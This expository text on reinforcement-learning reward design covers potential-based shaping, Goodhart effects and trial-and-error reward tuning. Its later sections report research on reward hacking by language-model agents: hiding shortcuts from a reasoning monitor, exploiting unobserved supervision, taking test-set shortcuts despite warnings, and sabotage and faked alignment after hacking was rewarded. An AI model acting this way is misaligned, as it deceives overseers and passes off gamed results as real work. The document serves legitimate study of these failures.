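Even a mistaken potential leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this fact when it obtains potentials with the help of models that interpret images. A simulator can also compute the potential from exact positions that the policy never observes, because the cancellation holds for any function of the state.

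Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a shaping reward must have the potential-based form if it depends only on the current step and has to be safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma warns that other bonuses may still be safe in a particular environment. A designer who uses one needs a separate argument that it is safe there.

The guarantee holds only if the shaping term uses the same γ as the return the agent maximises. In an endless task, γ must also be below 1 and the potential must stay within fixed limits, so that the final term fades to zero. Klassen adds that with γ = 1, every policy must eventually end the episode. The potential may change during training, but the shaping term must then use the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent reached it. Algorithms that reuse stored experience can easily apply the wrong versions,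 and then the terms no longer cancel.

### Endings and time limits

In a finite episode, the final term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. The standard fix, which Müller and Kudenko credit to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ, is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

In one example, a robot starts 10 metres from its goal, and the potential is 10 minus the distance remaining. Reaching the goal earns 5, falling into a pit earns −5, and there is no discounting. If the pit is one metre from the goal and keeps its potential of 9, falling in returns −5 + 9 = 4, which is more than the 0 for standing still. If the pit's potential is zero, the last step cancels the shaping reward the robot has accumulated, and falling in returns −5.

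Some reward functions deliberately leave the final potential uncancelled. The distance term in Lunar Lander is a difference of potentials with γ = 1, but a craft that stops away from the pad is still penalized for its remaining distance. The term therefore defines part of the task as well as guiding the agent.

Setting the potential to zero at terminal states also weakens the guidance. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, when the agent is rewarded only at the goal, this rule gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, however close the agent came. The paper's method leaves terminal potentials as they are. In exchange for faster learning, it gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

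Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when an episode reaches a time limit, which is correct if the learning algorithm counts only the rewards up to the cut-off. But many algorithms add an estimate of the return after the cut-off, as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends when the limit exists only for training. That estimate is learned from the shaped rewards, so it already includes −Φ for the last state. In that case the designer should keep the last state's potential unchanged, because setting it to zero would subtract it twice.

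### Why an unchanged optimum can still be hard to learn

The theorem describes the best policy, but an agent may take very long to find it. Müller and Kudenko showed this on the 25-by-25 grid with an ideal potential, equal to the true best return available from each state. Every optimal move then earns exactly 0 and every other move earns less, which should make the best moves easy to identify. The agent kept a table of estimated action values. When all the estimates started at 0, it learned quickly, though its results took much longer to settle. When they started at 1 or −1, it did not converge within 100,000 steps.

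The agent chooses actions by comparing their estimated values. If the estimates start too high, each action turns out worse than expected when tried, so the agent has to try all of them, perhaps many times. If they start too low, the first action it tries looks better than the untried ones, so it keeps repeating that action even if it is a poor choice.

The starting estimates matter so much because they have the same effect as shaping. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose estimates start higher by Φ(s). For common ways of choosing actions, the two agents behave identically. Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence does not automatically carry over to neural networks.

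The size of the potential also matters. In the pit example, the robot can step into the goal from a state with a potential as high as 9. At that maximum, the shaping term is −9 and the goal reward is 5, so the final step earns −4. The whole trip still returns 5, but early in training the agent gets a negative reward for reaching the goal. For estimates that start at 0, Müller and Kudenko's inequalities require every potential to be smaller than the goal reward, which is 5 here.

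Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative when an agent makes a small amount of progress. With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from a potential of 50 to 50.4 receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 = −0.104. Starting from 50, it must gain more than about 0.5 in a single step for the shaping reward to be positive.

Evidence on how much shaping helps is mixed. Müller and Kudenko tested it on Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum to climb a hill. They used speed as the potential and shifted it by various constants. Only two of the shifts, one of them zero, produced agents that solved the task reliably, and an agent without shaping did not solve it reliably either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot, found that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping. The main advantage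 of the potential-based terms was that they were easier to tune, because changes in their size mattered much less.

A good potential approximates the best return the agent can still get. For a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and made the result negative. An agent 10 cells from the goal has a potential of −12.5, because it will need about 12.5 steps to get there.

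### Fading, better starting points and staged bonuses

If a useful hint does not fit the potential-based form, the designer can fade it out. The agent learns from the task reward plus β times the shaping reward, and β falls from 1 to 0 during training, so by the end the agent learns from the task reward alone. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method of this kind, policy-invariant explicit shaping.

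An agent can still learn bad habits while the bonus fades. In Klassen's row with the one-sided bonus, a trip back and forth earns 3β − 2, which is positive while β is above two thirds. If β falls steadily, the agent spends the first third of the fade learning to shuttle and must unlearn it afterwards. Training therefore has to continue for some time after β reaches 0. Changing the reward also changes the values the agent is trying to estimate.

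Knox and colleagues suggest a related schedule for driving. A car that cannot yet drive well may learn never to move if the collision penalty is realistic. The designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The true reward function stays fixed while this temporary adjustment changes.

Another option is to leave the reward alone and give the agent a better start. The agent might begin with a policy that imitates a scripted controller, or with rough estimates of the return from each state. This cannot alter the ranking of behaviours, because the reward has not changed. But it requires a controller or estimates, and starting values are harder to set in a neural network than in a table.

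Long tasks often have natural stages. Ng and colleagues tested a grid in which the agent must pick up four flags in order and then go to the goal. The state includes n, the number of flags collected so far, and the potential is

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where t is an estimate of the number of steps needed. If t = 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The agent cannot collect a flag twice, so it cannot earn the same 8 points again. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the guarantee also holds when the potential depends on the history of states, which allows a designer to reward subgoals only in the right order.

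Many designers use a simpler version, a one-off bonus for each stage. Four bonuses of 8 limit the bonus total to 32, so the agent cannot keep earning points by repeating stages. However, it keeps the bonuses even if it never reaches the goal. If a stage is only the designer's guess at a good route, the bonus can also reward a detour. With a penalty of 1 per step, a bonus of 8 makes up to 7 extra steps worthwhile. The record of completed stages must not reset within an episode, or a robot could repeatedly drop an object and earn the bonus for lifting it again.

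### Two functions and two curves

Knox and colleagues advise designers to define the true reward and the shaping reward separately and to report both returns. They closely examined eight driving papers that used shaping, and none described this separation. In code, one function computes the true reward and another computes the shaping reward. The agent trains on their sum, and the training log records each one.

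The row of positions shows why plotting only the total return is not enough. Suppose an agent with the one-sided bonus starts by going straight to the goal and gradually learns to make 50 trips back and forth first. Its total return rises from 106 to 156, which looks like progress, but separate curves show the task return falling from 97 to −3 while the shaping return rises from 9 to 159. When the shaping return rises and the task return stays flat or falls, that is a reason to stop the run and watch some episodes.

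Potential-based shaping allows a stricter check, which the designer can run on a few handcrafted episodes before any training. If the potential Φ is zero at every terminal state, the discounted sum of shaping rewards over a complete episode must equal −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Any other value points to a mistake in the code, such as a terminal state with nonzero potential or a shaping term that uses a different γ from the return.

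The log must use the discounted sum of the shaping rewards. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, an agent that stands still for 100 steps collects an undiscounted total of 100 shaping points, while one that walks straight to the goal in ten steps collects 14.5, but the discounted total is 10 for both.

A correct potential-based curve stays flat for a fixed starting state, so it cannot show whether the agent is getting closer to the goal. Logging the highest potential reached in each episode does show this. With staged bonuses, a shaping return stuck at its maximum and a low task return mean that the agent completes the stages but fails to finish the task. During a fade, a drop in the task return as β approaches 0 suggests that the policy still depends on the guidance. In all these cases, the designer should choose the final policy by its task return.

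## How a reward comes to pay for the wrong behaviour

Even without shaping, a reward function can give its highest return to unwanted behaviour. Most documented cases involve one of four mechanisms: the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, it can satisfy a measurement in an unintended way, the simulator has a bug, or a reward term is computed from the wrong data. The mechanism determines which part of the environment the designer has to repair.

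Other researchers divide the failures differently. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses six categories, including reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the code or sensors that produce its reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls the line between tampering and other exploits imprecise, because a reward function can penalise tampering too if the simulator's state records it.

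### Repeatable bonuses and loose measurements

In the video game CoastRunners, players race motorboats and score points by hitting targets along the course. The game does not directly reward progress towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise the score, which researchers assumed would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after being hit, and it circled there, timing its movement to hit each target just as it reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

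The boat earns points by circling for as long as the game continues, just as the bicycle did by riding in circles. DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as shaping rewards that changed the best policy. If each target disappeared for good after one hit, the boat could score only three hits in the lagoon and would have to continue along the course to earn more.

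In the next case, the agent had to reach a certain measurement to collect the reward, but it could do so in more than one way. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red brick on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, and the agent flipped the brick upside down, which raised the underside without stacking the brick.

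To see why this worked, suppose both bricks are 5 cm tall. The table gives the height of two points on the red brick in three handcrafted end states.

| Red brick | Height of underside | Height of centre |
|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Stacked on the blue brick | 5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Upside down on the table | 5 cm | 2.5 cm |

The brick's underside is at the same height whether the brick is flipped or stacked, and flipping is much easier. The height of the brick's centre distinguishes the two. However, an arm that holds the brick 7.5 cm above the table would also satisfy that measurement, so the reward should also check that the bricks are touching and that the gripper has let go.

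Image-based measurements have similar gaps. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the learned model that produced its reward.

### Simulator bugs and misread data

Sometimes the reward formula is reasonable but the simulator gives it a wrong number. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, describes such a case. These algorithms keep the highest-scoring candidates and vary them, so they exploit errors in a score much as reinforcement learning does.

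In the 1990s, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. A good solution had to stop the plane while keeping the forces on it low. Solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately, but they produced forces too large for the program to store, so it recorded them as zero. In the same way, a counter that holds values up to 255 returns to 0 when it reaches 256.

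The fix for this problem has to correct the arithmetic or reject any episode whose forces exceed a physical limit. Changing the weights would not have helped, because the score already favoured low forces. Better optimisation can expose bugs that weaker agents never reach. Skalse and colleagues cite work on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, in which an agent learned a cartwheel that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

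A reward term can also score the wrong data. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a language model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by solving its tasks properly or by no longer mentioning its shortcuts there.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

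This was a single small run, and Google did not use it in any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the explanation. A larger penalty on the same text would only have strengthened the incentive not to mention hacking, so a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts has to be computed from the solution.

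### Why optimisation widens a small gap

An untrained agent rarely triggers flaws like these. If one random episode in 10,000 earns extra reward through a flaw, a designer who watches 100 early episodes has a 99% chance of seeing no such episode, and the reward may track the task closely in all the others. But training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned more reward than usual, including the exploit, and each repetition is another chance to improve the exploit. By the end of training, nearly every episode can include it.

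A reward with no such loophole can still cause harm by leaving something out. Skalse and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about rewards that depend on only some of the qualities people care about. Under certain assumptions about costs and diminishing returns, optimising such a reward can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad. Because the agent has limited resources, it takes them from whatever the reward does not measure.

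Limits on what the agent can do also explain why performance may improve before it gets worse. Suppose a delivery robot has ten parcels and earns 1 point for each delivery and 1 for each label scan. Its owner values each delivery at 2 points and each scan at −1, because scanning wastes battery. The robot has time for up to 30 scans.

| Stage of training | Deliveries | Scans | Reward | Value to the owner |
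|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both have increased together | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Only scans can still increase | 10 | 30 | 40 | −10 |

At first, the robot delivers more parcels and scans more, and the owner benefits overall. Once it has delivered every parcel, it can raise its reward only by scanning more, which leaves the owner worse off.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its return rises fastest.

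When the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction almost always improves both at first. When the policy reaches a face of the shape, it has to turn and move along that face, which still increases the proxy but may reduce the true reward. In the robot example, the two directions are about 72 degrees apart, and the face is the limit of ten parcels.

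To see how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small grids, trees and random environments. For each one they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies increasingly far from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

That figure shows that a drop can occur without a bug or an obviously bad term. It is not an estimate of how often designers make harmful mistakes, because designers do not choose rewards at random. Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop training and proved that it avoids the drop.

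### Stronger agents and sudden drops

Before that work, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied reward hacking in larger simulators, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards by hand for four environments: traffic control, COVID-19 response, blood glucose monitoring and the Atari game Riverraid. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings.

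Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, the precision of the actions, the amount of noise in the observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

In some settings, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. One traffic task put a few self-driving cars among human drivers at a highway merge. The true reward measured average commuting time, and the proxy measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop a self-driving car on the ramp so that traffic already on the highway could keep moving quickly.

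Average speed can be higher when a car waits on the ramp than when it merges. In a simplified case, nine cars drive at 100 km/h while a tenth waits, so the average is 90 km/h. If the tenth car merges and everyone slows to 70 km/h, the average drops by 20 km/h, even though the tenth driver is now moving.

A designer who tested only the smaller networks would not have seen this behaviour. Nor would a designer who looked only at the proxy reward, because that reward goes up when the car blocks the ramp. The designer has to check the task metric again whenever the agent becomes more capable.

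### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a designer could rule out such drops in advance. They call two reward functions hackable if, for some pair of policies π and π′,

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here J₁ is the expected return under the true reward and J₂ the expected return under the proxy. Changing from policy π′ to π raises J₂ but lowers J₁. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, so raising J₂ never lowers J₁. An unhackable proxy can still give equal expected returns to policies whose true expected returns differ.

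Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom, at 1 point each, is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it never gains proxy reward by making the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

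Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy of 1 point per room is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5 points to the owner, above the kitchen alone, worth 3.

These examples assume that the robot follows a fixed plan. The main theorem covers all policies, including those that act partly at random, and shows that a proxy is unhackable in only two cases. Either the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same return.

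The earlier driving example shows why randomness matters so much. Its returns of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash can serve as the true values, while the proxy sets the crash at −20. Both put the three outcomes in the same order. Now consider a policy that completes three trips in four and crashes on the other:

$$J_1 = 0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times (-50) = -5$$

$$J_2 = 0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times (-20) = 2.5$$

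The proxy ranks this driver above the parked car, but the true reward ranks the driver below it. Random policies can produce any mixture of outcomes, so even a small error in the relative size of two penalties makes the two functions rank some mixture differently. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies.

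Their definition is deliberately strict. A reward function fails if a harmful change of policy is possible, even if training would never produce it. Almost every practical reward function fails, including many that produce good agents.

Later work uses a more practical threshold. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as typical human driving in the traffic simulator. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states their definition, such a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy does worse than the base policy on the true reward:

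$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The two definitions can disagree about the delivery robot. Suppose the fully trained robot makes ten deliveries and has time for only 12 scans, which is worth 8 points to the owner. Two fewer scans would have raised that to 10, so the proxy is hackable under the stricter definition. But if the robot made two deliveries and no scans before training, worth 4 points, training has still helped the owner, and the newer definition does not count this as reward hacking. With 30 scans, the value drops to −10, below the base policy's 4, so both definitions count it.

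### Reward hacking in language-model agents

A language model may infer what the designer wanted, which could make it less likely to take a shortcut. But it can also find shortcuts that a simpler agent would miss, especially where a grader can be fooled.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017. In several of these, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a circuit, and it earns reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. But it can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow.

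Four models played without any training on these tasks. In one Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini got stuck in the back-and-forth loop, and its written reasoning included a remark that it had been oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, with an average hidden reward of 48.4. These results are hard to interpret because the prompts did not state the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its average hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. So some of what looked like hacking was probably confusion about the task.

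The training experiments are more informative. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The algorithm compares several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Before training, the models did badly on both scores, with no sign of the gap that appeared later.

After training on Boat Race, the two largest models had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. The untrained Qwen3 model that completed laps had an observed reward of 24. The loop therefore earns almost as much observed reward as proper laps, so an agent that has learned the loop has little to gain by switching to laps.

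Another environment, Absent Supervisor, has a short route through a tile that the agent should avoid, but the agent is penalised for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the short route. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. Unlike many of the stronger agents in Pan and colleagues' experiments, the larger model earned a higher hidden reward, but the gap between observed and hidden reward remained.

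Çağatan and Zhao tried rewarding individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves and adding a bonus for randomness, but none of these fixed the problem. They attribute the problem to the models' initial competence. A model that can read the grid heads straight for the nearest reward and never tries the safe route, so training has no good attempt to reinforce.

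Smaller models also learned to walk into water on a task called Island Navigation, which ended the episode and stopped the penalty for each step, as jumping into the pit did in the earlier example. One run of a 14-billion-parameter model reached the real goal, but other runs of the same model did not reliably reach it.

### Shortcuts in data analysis

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking on tasks closer to real work. An agent receives a training table and a public test table, and must improve its prediction score on the public one. The benchmark then calculates the same score on a hidden table. Each task includes an optional shortcut that helps only on the public table. The experiment tests how existing agents pursue a score, without training them further.

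In one task, every row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. The agent has to predict

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

The first term depends on 50 features, x, and the agent can learn it legitimately. The offset b_e differs for each entity and is unrelated to the features. The same entities appear in the training and public tables, so an agent can estimate an entity's offset by averaging its known values. This method doesn't work for the new entities in the hidden table.

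In a second task, the training table contains hidden near-copies of the public rows. In a third, the labels are chosen by coin flip, so an honest agent's expected accuracy is no better than 50%.

Seven agents each made 180 attempts. Half of the attempts included a warning against shortcuts such as duplicated rows and overlapping entities. Two language models judged whether each final solution was a hack. The table shows the percentage of attempts they classified as hacks.

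| Agent | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All agents | 60.2 | 54.0 |

Agents hacked in 57.1% of attempts across both conditions. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared entities and 72.5% on the one with near-copies, but only 16.3% on the one with random labels. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading, because it ran no recorded experiments in more than half of its attempts. It hacked in 46.8% of the attempts where it did run them.

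Without the warning, it is debatable whether the entity shortcut is a hack. An analyst who expected to see the same customers again would sensibly use their past averages, and the prompt asked only for a better public score. The 54.0% rate with the warning is stronger evidence, because those agents had instructions to avoid this method. Where both judges found a hack, six of the seven agents also seemed aware of the problem in at least 88% of cases.

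Some models hack less readily. For EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models, another open family, generalised it much more easily after training on examples.

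Newer models may also cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports findings that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### When rewarded hacks spread

A language model that learns to exploit one reward may go on to exploit others, whereas an agent that learns to circle a lagoon has learned little that applies outside its game. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples of hacks that cause minor harm. Successful hacking on tasks where it causes serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and had similar structures, which probably helped the behaviour carry over.

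MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) found broader effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about hacking strategies, through either extra training documents or prompts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models.

As expected, the model learned to exploit its reward. It also cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to share its developers' aims. As a coding agent, it sometimes attempted sabotage, including on the code for the paper itself. When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts improved its behaviour in chat-like tests, but problems remained in agentic ones.

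*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes three measures that worked against the wider harm caused by reward hacking: preventing the hacks, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the exploit was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack, but the behaviour did not spread in the same way. This suggests that the wider harm comes partly from rewarding a model for something it regards as forbidden.

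The same post describes a 2026 reproduction by the UK AI Security Institute, using open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. These models consistently learned to hack the reward, but only some models and runs showed wider misbehaviour. A flawed reward can therefore cause problems outside its own environment, though it does not always.

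## Why tuning a reward through training runs misleads

Designers often discover flaws like these only after training an agent and watching it. In the usual process, as Knox describes it, the designer writes a candidate reward, picks a learning algorithm and trains a policy. If the policy looks wrong, the designer changes the reward and repeats the process. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers jokingly call this "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network.

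Knox and colleagues learned from the authors how the rewards in eight driving papers were designed, and all eight were designed by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 experienced practitioners had used trial and error for their most recent reward. Most judged the reward by watching the trained agent, and only two scored example trajectories.

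The result of a training run depends on both the reward and the learner, meaning the learning algorithm and its settings. Trial and error is still appealing because two plausible rewards for the same task can produce very different agents. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes an automated system that wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button, and trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did.

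### The Hungry Thirsty grid

Booth and colleagues studied this problem in a small world called Hungry Thirsty, which they adapted from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. The agent spends 200 steps on a grid of 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 cells. Food is in one corner, water in another, and walls block some moves between cells. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink.

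The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to the water.

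The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it completely. Booth and colleagues write them in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is identical to the task metric. Other choices add shaping, for example by penalising hunger or rewarding the agent for having drunk. The reward cannot depend on the agent's position, which leaves less room for shaping than in most simulators.

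### Rankings that change with the learner

For their first experiment, Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1. They excluded rewards that obviously favour staying at the water, leaving 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each for 2,000 episodes, using Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values. They ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the task metric over all of training, then changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the same rewards again.

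To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
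| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, A2C or DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| Algorithm, PPO or DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| Algorithm, DDQN or Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| Algorithm, A2C or Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A tau of 0.12 means that the two rankings agree on about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. So knowing which of two rewards does better at one discount factor barely helps predict which will do better at another.

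Changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour is best, so some of the disagreement in those results may reflect a changed task rather than how the agent learns. The learning rate only controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates and cannot change the task, so its tau of 0.11 is cleaner evidence of the learner's effect.

PPO, A2C and DDQN, which are common algorithms that use neural networks, take much longer to train, so Booth and colleagues compared algorithms on only 107 rewards. Experts had written these rewards by hand, and every reward made the right behaviour optimal in easy layouts. With 107 rewards, chance alone can move tau by about 0.13 in either direction. The results are therefore compatible with weak but not strong agreement between most pairs of algorithms.

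Some rewards worked much better with one algorithm than with another. With [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents spent an average of 232,055 of a million training steps not hungry, while A2C agents averaged just 107 steps. Booth and colleagues chose this reward because the gap was so wide, and choosing that way tends to exaggerate the gap. When they repeated the comparison with 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1].

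Booth and colleagues call this problem overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data well but does badly on new data. A reward r₁ is overfit to a learner D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse with D₁ but better across a wider range of learners D:

$$E[M \mid r_1, D_1] > E[M \mid r_2, D_1] \quad\text{but}\quad E[M \mid r_1, D] < E[M \mid r_2, D]$$

Here M is the task metric. A designer who tries rewards with a single learner can see only the left-hand comparison.

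### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, an hour each to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. They had to train at least three agents, and those whose agents finished in the top ten won a bonus.

To check the submitted rewards, the researchers computed the best policy under each one directly, so a weak learning algorithm could not affect the check. They compared each policy's score on the task metric with that of the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. In the easier arrangement, with food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, but only 47% were when food and water were as far apart as possible.

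Participants could easily miss this error in training runs. Each new agent got a random layout, and food and water are in opposite corners, the hardest case, in only 4 of the 12 possible layouts. A single run therefore had a two-in-three chance of not including that case. Participants tried about four different rewards on average, so they probably never tested many of them on it.

Many participants also overfitted. The researchers retrained each participant's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as overfitting if a reward the participant had tried and rejected beat the final choice with at least one of these algorithms, using a threshold of four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode. This definition is generous. Under it, 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts overfitted.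 When the researchers averaged over all three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants overfitted.

Participant P20 first tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Dividing the second reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the first, so much of the drop may come from the size of the numbers. Multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change how it ranks behaviour, but it can disrupt the training of a neural network whose settings suit smaller rewards.

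Almost all participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. The study covers only one small world, with a known task metric and a one-hour limit. Designers working with a more complex simulator have more time but also many more ways to make a mistake.

### Finding the error by hand

Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good it is to be in each state. One of them, P25, considered being neither hungry nor thirsty the best state and gave it 1.0, and considered being both the worst and gave it −1.0. P25 also considered thirst worse than hunger, and so gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty.

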